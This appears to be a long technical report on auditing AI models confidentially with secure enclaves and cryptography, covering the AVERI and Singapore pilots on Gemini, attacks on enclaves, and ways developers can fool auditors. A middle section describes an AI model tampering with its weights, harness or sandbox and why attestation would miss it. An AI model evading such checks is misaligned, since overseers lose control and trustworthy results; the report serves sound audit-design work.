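Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions; XSum, which has news articles to summarize; and ToxicChat, which they used to count toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave and an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU).

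| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
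| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but the prices in their table are $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. Dividing $2.61, the price on an ordinary processor with no enclave, by the GPU price gives about 21.7.

Most of the 48-fold difference comes from running a language model without a GPU, which Nitro enclaves didn't support. Very little comes from the enclave's protections. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than an ordinary machine. It cost about twice as much, mainly because the host needs part of the machine, so the experimenters had to rent a larger one. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with enclave support to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold.

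If the model in the running example writes 200 tokens in reply to each of the 500 questions, it produces 100,000 tokens. That costs $5.80 and takes about 15 hours in the enclave, compared with 12 cents and just over eight minutes on the GPU. An audit of an AI agent that produces 100 million tokens would cost $5,800 and take one such enclave nearly 21 months.

The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the scores. The compressed model's three MMLU scores are within a few points of one another, and chance alone would move a score on 500 questions by about two points. The uncompressed model did better, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its precision and to differences in how much text the models could take in at once. Part of the gap comes from the format of the replies. Counting only those the scoring program could read raises the enclave's accuracy from 51.4% to 57.4%.

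These results also suggest that how far a developer can rely on an audit of a compressed copy depends on the test. The compressed model was a good stand-in for the full model on toxicity, where the rates were 2.4% and 2.6%, or 12 and 13 replies out of 500. On MMLU it would have understated the full model's ability by 7.5 percentage points. An auditor testing for dangerous knowledge would worry about this kind of error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

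### Approving code that one side may not read

Both sides must approve the code that runs in the enclave. This is easy in the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who has more money without revealing their balances. The program compares two numbers and outputs which is larger, so both people can read all of it before entering their balances.

Code for an AI audit is hard to share because it can reveal things each side wants to keep secret. The developer supplies inference code, which runs questions through the weights to produce answers and may reveal how the company built its model. The auditor supplies scoring code, which reveals what the auditor is looking for. But if both sides hide their code, the auditor has to approve a program that might send its questions to the developer, and the developer has to approve one that might leak its weights. *Attestable Audits* proposes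 either running any hidden code in a sandbox or having the developer publish the model code and keep only the weights secret.

Trask and colleagues propose an allow-list instead. Secret inference code is built from small operations that aren't secret, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and open-source libraries such as PyTorch and Jax provide most of these. The developer's secret is how it arranges them. So the developer reveals as much of its code as it can and blacks out the rest. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or write it anywhere it would leak from.

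Suppose a hidden passage of code multiplies matrices, adds the results and picks the most likely next word. It passes the check, so the auditor learns that it can't transmit anything, but not what it computes. It would fail if it also opened a network connection. The auditor can hide parts of its scoring code in the same way, using a list of functions that can't leak the weights.

The two sides also need their programs to work together before either sees the other's. Each can therefore upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns outputs in the same format. The other side writes and tests its code against the mock, then submits the finished code for approval.

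The allow-list addresses only confidentiality. A developer could use permitted arithmetic to write code that recognises certain kinds of question and makes the model answer them more cautiously. The auditor would then get a misleading score, even though nothing had left the enclave improperly. The list also doesn't control what hidden code puts into the model's answers, which have to leave the enclave in some form if anyone is to read them.

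### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilots

In 2024 OpenMined tried the procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the trial as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation and then carry it out. None of the material was secret. OpenAI's old GPT-2 model stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

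Both sides could read all the code and see the model's design. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the other 96% working out what to run and approving it.

The two pilots in 2026 used real secrets. AVERI, the nonprofit auditor, ran the first, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fast and cheap model from Google DeepMind. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. The Singapore institute wrote its own private prompts to test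 whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

For the AVERI run, Google streamed its weights into an enclave on its own cloud, on a machine with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither auditor could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code.

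Trask and colleagues are not entirely consistent about what left the enclave. Their diagram of the general method shows only aggregate metrics going to the auditor. But in their account of the AVERI pilot, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff evaluated them, so the agreed result seems to have been the answers themselves rather than a score. This suits an auditor who wants people to judge borderline answers, and the developer exposes no more than it would through an ordinary API.

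The American government is interested in the method too. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations where the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

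### Where the pilots fell short of the design

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilots, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." In their technical report, Trask and colleagues give reasons to qualify that claim, each concerning one of the checks the auditor makes before sending its questions.

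The first problem was that AVERI had to accept some hidden code that neither it nor the tool could check. To use the allow-list throughout, Google would have had to run Gemini entirely on operations from open-source libraries, which the team judged too large an engineering job for the project.

The measurement also gave weaker assurance than it should have, because AVERI could compare it with Google's published value but not with one from an independent rebuild. Google publishes the expected values for the enclave's operating system, along with the source code, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build takes a private signing key as an input, so nobody without the key can produce an identical copy.

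The attestation had a similar weakness, because Google's own services signed and verified the report. In the general design, each party checks the chip maker's signature itself instead of relying on a central service. The 2024 trial had no secrets to protect, but it was better in this one respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and used attestation services from Microsoft and Nvidia, while the stand-in model came from Anthropic.

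None of this is evidence that Google looked at the prompts, and the gaps look fixable. A pilot on another company's cloud, with the auditor checking the chip makers' signatures directly, would depend much less on Google. The builds would be reproducible if the private key were used to sign the finished software instead of being built into it. Replacing Gemini's proprietary routines would probably take the most work, and larger models are likely to need more engineering. Trask and colleagues say that future work will return to these problems.

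### How much the protection slows a model down

Trask and colleagues say their method adds less than 5% to the computing time. They take this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the GPU, and don't report a measurement from the pilots. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since measured the slowdown on a much larger model. McCann-Sayles and Verma report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). They write for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

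GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, ran across eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. With ordinary software, the enclave slowed it by 6.7% in one set of measurements and 11.1% in another. Both slowdowns are small enough that few auditors would object.

The slowdown was much larger when the auditor looked inside the model. Pour Demain used a tool that copies out the model's activations as it runs, and the enclave slowed this work by 33% to 38%. The GPU computes at nearly full speed in an enclave, but its link to the main processor is slower because everything sent over it must be encrypted. Normally the software records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce one token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't work with a recording, so the main processor has to send each instruction separately over the encrypted link.

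McCann-Sayles and Verma confirmed this by removing the tool but leaving the recording switched off. The enclave still slowed the model by 33.1%, so the copying added little. They suggest turning off the recording only for the layers that the auditor wants to examine, though nobody had yet tried this on the platform. Even without an enclave, switching off the recording made the model about 3.6 times slower by their timings. An auditor who wants to study activations therefore loses more time to the tool than to the encryption.

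The measurements also show that enclaves can now handle larger models than they could recently. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that GPU enclaves couldn't span several GPUs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one, but the leading models need many, often spread over several machines. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of machines as their next milestone. They also say that the main bottleneck is now drafting legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than computing time. The 2024 trial also suggests this, but its test had only five rows, so any discussion would have seemed slow by comparison.

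### No published scores

None of the organisations involved appears to have published a score for Gemini from either pilot. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the "methodology and findings", but that report describes the method and gives no results for the model's safety. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest of AI policy news, says that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures.

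AVERI says it took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies and their executives, though it accepts credits for using their models, including from Google DeepMind. This makes it less likely that money influenced the report, but outsiders haven't read the report, so they can't judge it.

The missing results could show whether secrecy changes the score. AVERI could run the same model on AILuminate's reserve prompts and on prompts that developers have already seen, then publish only the difference. A large gap would suggest that the model had learned from the familiar prompts, provided the two sets were equally hard. If there were no gap, secrecy would have made little difference for this model and benchmark, and auditors could pay for an enclave only when the test questions are dangerous in themselves.

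## What the hardware asks both sides to trust, and the cryptographic alternatives

In the double-blind pilots, Google and its auditors didn't have to trust each other with their secrets, but they all had to trust a chip. An attestation proves only that somebody signed a particular hash with a key certified by the chip's maker. To conclude that their weights and questions are safe, the developer and auditor have to assume five other things.

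| Assumption | What it covers | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's keys are safe | Only genuine chips can sign reports | An attacker signs a report for an ordinary computer, reads everything both sides send to it and invents the score |
| The closed firmware works | The chip isolates the enclave and hashes its software correctly | The host reads the enclave's memory, or the chip reports the wrong software |
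| Nobody attacks the machine physically | Whoever has custody of the server leaves its hardware alone | The attacker reads secrets from memory and may get the signing key too |
| Side channels reveal little | The host can't work out secrets from timing, memory use or power consumption | Parts of the questions or weights leak while the attestation stays correct |
| The measurement is complete | The hash covers everything that affects the run | The hash matches, but the program behaves differently from the one both sides approved |

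A leaked key is probably the worst of these failures, because an attacker can use a key extracted from one chip to sign reports for another machine, including the one that runs the audit. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes that such keys have leaked before. It adds that a report can identify the individual chip, so an auditor could agree on one chip beforehand and reject reports from any other.

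The measurement can be incomplete even if the chip works correctly. Gloria Z cites a review of WhatsApp's private AI service in which the security firm Trail of Bits treated incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities. Settings passed to a program at launch may change what it does without changing its hash. In the running example, one such setting might turn on a log of every question.

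Hashing a model has a similar problem. If the enclave hashes six weights as a plain list, the developer could arrange them as a table with two rows and three columns, or as one with three rows and two columns. These are different models with the same hash, so the hash has to cover each table's shape as well as its numbers.

### What a launch measurement misses

The hashes that the machine takes as it starts go into a register, a small protected store in the hardware. When a layer of software loads a new component x, the register's value R changes as follows:

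R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Because each new value depends on the old one, software can add to the record but can't remove an earlier entry. An attacker who later takes over the machine can't hide which operating system it started with.

But the attacker can stop adding entries, because the register changes only when a program sends it another hash, and nothing forces a compromised program to send one. ANSSI describes a related gap, where software can add memory pages after launch without their contents ever appearing in the attestation.

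This is a problem for the suggestion by Trask and colleagues that attestation would halt the machine if a model tampered with its weights, its sandbox or its harness (the program that gives it tasks and tools). Here is what the launch measurement would do in some plausible cases:

- The model edits the harness's file on disk. The register still holds the hash of the original file, so a new report looks the same as the old one.
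- The model changes its weights in memory. In the AVERI pilot the weights arrived after the enclave had started, so the launch measurement didn't include them. A program could hash them on arrival, but it would have to hash them again to notice a change.
- The model uses a bug to take over a program that is already running. No file has changed, so even a program that rehashed every file would find nothing wrong.

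Trask and colleagues' warning about remote logins would also be unnecessary if any code change automatically stopped the machine, so their suggestion doesn't follow from the design they describe.

A different design could come closer. The operating system could make the program files read-only and check each piece against a known hash on every read. A monitor that the model can't reach could rehash the weights during the test and halt the machine if they changed. Checking only at the end wouldn't be enough, because the model could restore the original weights first. Gloria Z describes a design by the company Tinfoil in which a small program runs before everything else, checks the configuration, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. That covers more of the starting conditions but provides little evidence about what happens an hour later.

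None of these checks would reliably catch a model that takes over a running program. An auditor worried about this would probably do better to cut off the enclave's network access, which limits the damage however the model escapes its sandbox.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025 university researchers published WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, three attacks on enclaves that required physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that WireTap mainly broke confidentiality and used equipment costing about $1,000, while Battering RAM mainly broke integrity and used equipment costing less than $50. Both of these attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

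TEE.fail worked on newer machines and matters more for AI audits. According to SecurityWeek, it could extract keys from the Intel and AMD technologies that protect whole virtual machines. An attacker could then use stolen attestation keys to bypass the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. Schneier (2025) adds in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, which a host that runs the machine can do without much difficulty.

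*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the researchers also forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at the highest trust level. If an attacker put the expected measurements in such a report, an auditor could follow every step of the usual procedure and still send its questions to the wrong machine.

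The makers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the scope of its memory encryption and that it would not list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that some newer processors have an optional mode that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to its position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD also declined to provide fixes, as it explained in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

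AMD hasn't applied this rule to every flaw. It issued updates for a problem in its security processor, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also needed physical access.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what people expect enclaves to protect against. The makers did state the limits in their documents, but some researchers who design AI audits claim more protection than the makers do. Schnabl and colleagues say that memory encryption keeps physical attackers out, and that their protocol also works with the Intel and AMD technologies that TEE.fail broke. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, which is too strong a claim after TEE.fail.

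The AVERI pilot ran in Google's own cloud, so the developer had physical custody of the machine. The chip makers had excluded physical attacks from their threat models. Nobody has suggested that Google attacked its own server, but AVERI relied on Google's good conduct more than the phrase "double-blind" implies.

A later attack was arguably more serious because AMD couldn't call it out of scope. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that researchers had found a way for a malicious cloud host to use motherboard firmware to read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge their attestations. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because cloud companies control it.

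Side channels fall between these cases. *SNPeek*, which presents a toolkit for measuring what enclaves leak, reports that AMD called all the techniques already known and out of scope, though AMD has added some related protections to newer chips. Developers and auditors can't rely on the chipmaker to fix every such leak, so they also have to look for leaks in their own software.

### How much protection enclaves still give

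ANSSI holds that enclaves are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who suspect their cloud provider to switch to one they trust or use their own hardware in a building they control. The agency still recommends turning on enclave protection as an extra layer, because it makes some attacks harder and adds little burden.

The agency also found that cloud customers at the time couldn't check the whole sequence of software in a protected virtual machine. The provider often supplies the first program to run, and customers may be unable to read or replace it. None of the main platforms had gone through Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products.

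Gloria Z is more optimistic, even about treaties between states. She calls today's enclaves unacceptably vulnerable for that purpose, but thinks most of their problems can be solved. Engineers know how to fix software bugs and incomplete measurements. Reproducible builds and open chip designs would take more money and cooperation, but projects such as OpenTitan have already put open designs into commercial products. She is least sure what to do about the signing keys, because a few companies create or certify all of them.

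These positions are compatible, since ANSSI was advising people about the products they could buy in 2025 and Gloria Z was asking what better products could do. For an audit with 500 ordinary questions, today's enclaves are probably good enough, because a large developer would risk a lot to steal questions worth fairly little. I would be much less comfortable relying on them to protect a leading model's weights on a server that a hostile state can physically access.

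 A developer in that position should keep the machine in a building it controls, and the auditor should then ask for a witness there.

### Using several makers' chips

As the earlier example with three enclaves showed, running the same audit on several makers' chips makes the score harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Let p be the probability that an attacker breaks any one platform, and n the number of platforms. If the failures are independent:

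- Probability of a forged result that all n platforms attest: pⁿ
- Probability that a secret loaded on all n platforms leaks: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the risks are:

| Platforms | Forged result | Leaked secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The forgery figures are too low because the failures aren't independent. TEE.fail affected Intel and AMD directly and Nvidia indirectly. If there were an additional 2% chance of a single attack that breaks all three platforms, the probability of a forged result would rise from 0.0125% to about 2%, roughly 160 times as high, while the probability of a leak would rise only from 14.3% to 16%.

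The leaks come from every platform holding a full copy of the secrets. If each platform held only a piece, and an attacker needed all three pieces, the probability of a leak would fall to 0.0125% under the original assumptions. But a single broken platform could then spoil the result, so the 14.3% risk would apply to the score instead of the secrets, unless the platforms had some way to check one another.

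### Computing on split secrets

Secure multi-party computation splits secrets into shares and doesn't need special hardware. Suppose the developer has a secret weight, 7. It picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, keeps it as the first share, and gives the auditor 68. The two shares add up to 108, which has a remainder of 7 when divided by 101 (40 + 68 ≡ 7 mod 101). The auditor learns nothing from 68 alone, because every possible weight is consistent with some first share.

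Addition is easy because neither side has to send the other anything during it. An auditor with a secret input of 5 can split it into 90 and 16 and give the developer the 90. The developer adds its two shares, 40 and 90, to get 130, which is 29 modulo 101. The auditor adds its own two, 68 and 16, to get 84. Together these make 113, which is 12 modulo 101, the sum of the developer's 7 and the auditor's 5.

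Multiplication is harder because (40 + 68) × (90 + 16) includes terms such as 40 × 16, where the developer holds one number and the auditor holds the other. In a common solution, the parties prepare random numbers a and b and their product c beforehand, and split them so that neither party learns their values. Here a is 20, b is 30 and c is 600, or 95 modulo 101.

| Value | Developer's share | Auditor's share | Total modulo 101 |
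|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 40 | 68 | 7 |
| Input y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| a | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| b | 50 | 81 | 30 |
| c = ab | 60 | 35 | 95 |
| d = x − a | 29 | 59 | 88 |
| e = y − b | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| Product xy | 66 | 70 | 35 |

The parties send each other their shares of d and e, so both learn that d is 88 and e is 76. This is safe because a and b are random and hide x and y. They then use the identity

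xy = c + db + ea + de

Each party computes its own share of the right-hand side, and only one of them adds the product de. The shares are 66 and 70, which add up to 35 modulo 101, as they should.

Each multiplication therefore requires an exchange of messages. Software can batch many multiplications into one exchange, but a language model has many layers, and each needs the results of the one before. If producing one token took 1,000 rounds of messages and each round took 40 milliseconds, the machines would spend 40 seconds waiting. Steps other than addition and multiplication, such as comparing two numbers, need extra rounds.

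*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, across three servers and took about five minutes to produce one token. At that speed, 500 multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers would take about 42 hours, or almost a year if the answers averaged 200 tokens each. Longer questions would increase both times.

PUMA assumes the servers are honest-but-curious and that no two of them collude. Defending against malicious servers requires extra checks and more time. The parties also have to agree on the computation, so the auditor would normally learn the model's architecture but not its weights.

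### Computing on encrypted questions

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The auditor encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, whose own machine runs the model on them and returns encrypted answers. The weights never leave the developer, and the developer can't read the questions or answers because only the auditor has the key.

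This would suit an audit very well if it were faster. Each operation adds a little random noise to the encrypted numbers, and multiplication adds the most. The computer has to clean up the noise before it swamps the answer, and the cleanup is slow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the method wasn't yet mature enough for AI models at the scale and speed people need. *Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported 37.3 seconds for one run of a BERT-based model with GPUs. BERT is a small model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't write replies.

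The auditor also has to trust the developer to use the right model, because homomorphic encryption protects both sides' secrets but doesn't prove which model produced the answers. A developer could run a more cautious model on the encrypted questions, and the answers would decrypt normally.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof has nearly the opposite strengths. The developer first publishes a commitment C to its weights W, mixed with a random number r so that nobody can test guesses about them. It then receives a question x, produces an answer y, and proves that it knows some W and r for which

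C = Commit(W, r) and f(W, x) = y

where f is the procedure for running the model. The auditor can check the proof without seeing W. If the developer swaps the model after publishing C, it can't produce a valid proof.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to evaluations in *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, showing how a developer could prove that a model with fixed, private weights had achieved a stated score on public data. This is a serious limitation for secret tests because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, the method assumes that the developer can see the whole audit. It works best for questions that the auditor will use once and then publish.

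These proofs take far longer to generate than the answers they cover. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in less than 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a model around a hundred times smaller. If the developer in the running example needed 15 minutes for each of 500 answers, the proofs would take just over five days. In the earlier cost comparison, a GPU generated the same answers in about eight minutes, though with a smaller model.

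That estimate allows for one proof per answer, however long the answer is. A language model can process a question and its finished answer in a single pass, which shows whether each token was the model's most likely choice. This check is enough only if the model always picks the most likely token. If it picks tokens at random, the proof has to cover the random choices too.

Proof systems have their own weaknesses. They usually require rounding the model's values to whole numbers, so the model in the proof may differ slightly from the one customers use. A bug in the proof software could also cause it to accept a false statement, and the auditor might not notice.

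### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Whom the parties must trust | Measured time | Largest model in the tests described | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip maker and whoever has custody of the machine | 7% to 11% slower for ordinary questions | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | A broken chip exposes the secrets and may allow a forged score |
| Multi-party computation | Three servers, to follow the procedure and not pool their shares | About 5 minutes per token | LLaMA-7B, 7 billion | Two servers collude and recover the secrets, or one alters the score |
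| Homomorphic encryption | The developer, to run the right model | 37.3 seconds per run | A BERT-based model, roughly 100 million | The developer runs a different model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software; the auditor must also show the developer its questions | Less than 15 minutes per run | 13 billion | The questions end up in training data, or a bug lets a false proof through |

The gap in model size largely explains why the pilots used enclaves. Someone who wants to test a leading model this year has little choice but to use one, even if they distrust the chip makers. The cryptographic methods are more realistic for small models and short answers, or for checking part of a larger run.

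Combining the methods can remove some of these weaknesses. If the three servers in a multi-party computation like PUMA's each ran in a different maker's enclave, an attacker would have to break two of the three to recover the secrets. With the earlier 5% chance for each platform, the attacker would succeed about 0.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% when every enclave holds a full copy. The attestations would also give each server some evidence that the others were following the procedure. However, the computation would still run at PUMA's speed.

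The developer and auditor could instead run the software that makes zero-knowledge proofs inside one enclave. The developer would publish a commitment to the weights and the auditor a commitment to the questions, and the enclave would prove that the committed model got the stated score on the committed questions. An attacker who broke the enclave could steal the weights and questions but couldn't forge the score. This setup would also hide the questions from the developer, as long as the enclave is secure.

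*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reduces the computation an enclave must do by sending the large matrix multiplications to a faster, untrusted processor and checking the results. To check that A × B = C, the enclave picks a random vector v and tests whether A(Bv) = Cv. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes over a thousand times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product by the standard method. The enclave can also disguise the inputs before sending them. The untrusted processor has access to the weights, which would be acceptable if the processor belonged to the developer. But Tramèr and Boneh tested the method on image-recognition networks, which are much smaller than today's language models.

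Spot checks are probably the easiest way to make the proofs practical when the developer is allowed to see the questions. The developer commits to its weights and all 500 answers, and the auditor then asks for proofs of 20 answers chosen at random. At 15 minutes each, the proofs take five hours. If the developer falsified 50 answers, the auditor would catch it about 88% of the time. If it falsified only five, the chance would be about 18.5%, well above the 4.8% that would deter the developer with $200 million to lose.

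## False inputs and leaking outputs

At best, the tools for secret computation guarantee that an agreed program f ran on a model M and a set of questions Q and returned f(M, Q). They can't show that M is the model customers will use, that Q is a fair test, or that the result is safe to release.

### Showing the auditor a different model

The developer could submit a cautious model for the audit and sell customers a more useful one. Serving customers from an enclave that checks the model's hash would expose the switch, but otherwise the auditor has to recognise the model from its behaviour. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about how the developer built it. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but a dishonest developer could put the same ID on two models, so a commitment to the weights would be safer.

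*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines ways to detect from outside that a developer has switched models. An auditor can ask the model its name, run a benchmark, or compare its answers statistically with those of a known copy. A developer can defeat the first two by recognising familiar prompts and sending only those to the right model. It can weaken the statistical comparison by using the substitute for a random share of the traffic. If the right model scores 70% on the auditor's 500 questions and the substitute 60%, sending one question in ten to the substitute lowers the expected score by only one point, to 69%, while chance alone moves such a score by about two points.

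The probabilities a model assigns to each next word reveal much more. They can expose even a compressed copy or a minor update, but only if the auditor has a reference copy to compare them with, and an auditor of a secret model doesn't. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) deals with companies that serve public models, for which anyone can obtain a reference copy. It also warns against unusual test questions, which a dishonest company could spot and reroute. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead looks for signs of a switch in the reasoning summaries that some services show, since auditors of those services rarely see anything deeper.

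A developer can run the correct weights and still mislead the auditor by changing the input. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) defines manipulation as the company returning the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor sent. In an enclave, the developer's inference code could add "be cautious" to every question without changing the hash of the weights. The auditor therefore also has to check the inference code and its settings, which AVERI could only partly do in the Gemini pilot.

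### Changing a few answers

A developer may not need to swap the model if it can alter a few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how few for a fairness audit. A company's model approves or rejects people, and the auditor compares the approval rates of two groups. The company fails if the gap d is larger than a tolerance ε. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit, so the company has to change at least

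(d − ε) × n_min

answers. If the audit covers 400 people in two equal groups and the gap is one percentage point too large, two changes are enough.

Companies have gamed audits this way. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements. Meta ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer of them than users did.

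One defence is for the auditor to collect cases where it already knows the right answer and check whether the company's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this fails if the company knows which cases the auditor has, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and honest. Private cases work better, but the auditor has to decide how many errors to tolerate. A strict limit may flag an honest company whose model makes mistakes, while a loose one makes cheating easier.

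Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the company which questions the auditor checks. The two sides agree on a large pool of candidate questions, and the company answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then looks up the answers to a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which entries the auditor reads. This is fast because the model has already run, and a lookup in a one-gigabyte table took about 0.12 seconds.

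The auditor also includes k canaries, which are questions whose true answers it has from elsewhere, such as the company's public service. If the company changes m of n answers, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor catches it with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

With five canaries and q at 80%, the auditor has a 2% chance of catching two changes in 400. Suppose instead that the 400 are a hidden sample from a pool of 2,000. By the paper's theorem, the company would have a 95% chance of passing with 220 changes, and the auditor would have a 37% chance of catching them.

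That overstates the improvement, because the theorem shows only that 220 changes are enough, and the company may need fewer. An ordinary sampling estimate gives about 84 changes and a 16% chance of detection, which is still eight times better than before. The theorem also applies in this example only if the tolerance is above 21 percentage points, which is very generous. In simulated audits on three datasets, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. That chance remained very low, even with 50 canaries, on a dataset where the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool.

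The method is less suitable for the running example. The developer would see every question in the pool, including the 500 that the auditor wants to keep secret. It could also answer the whole pool with a more cautious model, without knowing which questions counted. Canaries might still expose the substitution, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, so one mismatch is weak evidence.

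### Tuning to the test, and leaked questions

The developer can also submit the right model after training it for the audit. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes benchmaxxing, in which a developer trains on similar questions or tunes the model to the test's format, from benchleaking, in which the test questions themselves enter the training data.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave four public base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, solved examples and a question from each of 20 benchmarks, then let them keep writing. Some models wrote out other test questions, with answers, that had not appeared in the prompt. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for nearly all of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and preserved a misspelling of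 "example". The researchers then recalculated each model's average score across the benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval questions leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

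ERNIE drops from first place to last. The leak is hard to dispute, but the new average is a poor estimate of ability because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have solved anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.66%, or six problems out of 164, even though it solved all six problems that hadn't leaked. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the rest. The effect of leakage could be larger than this six-point gap, since a model may have seen questions that it didn't recite.

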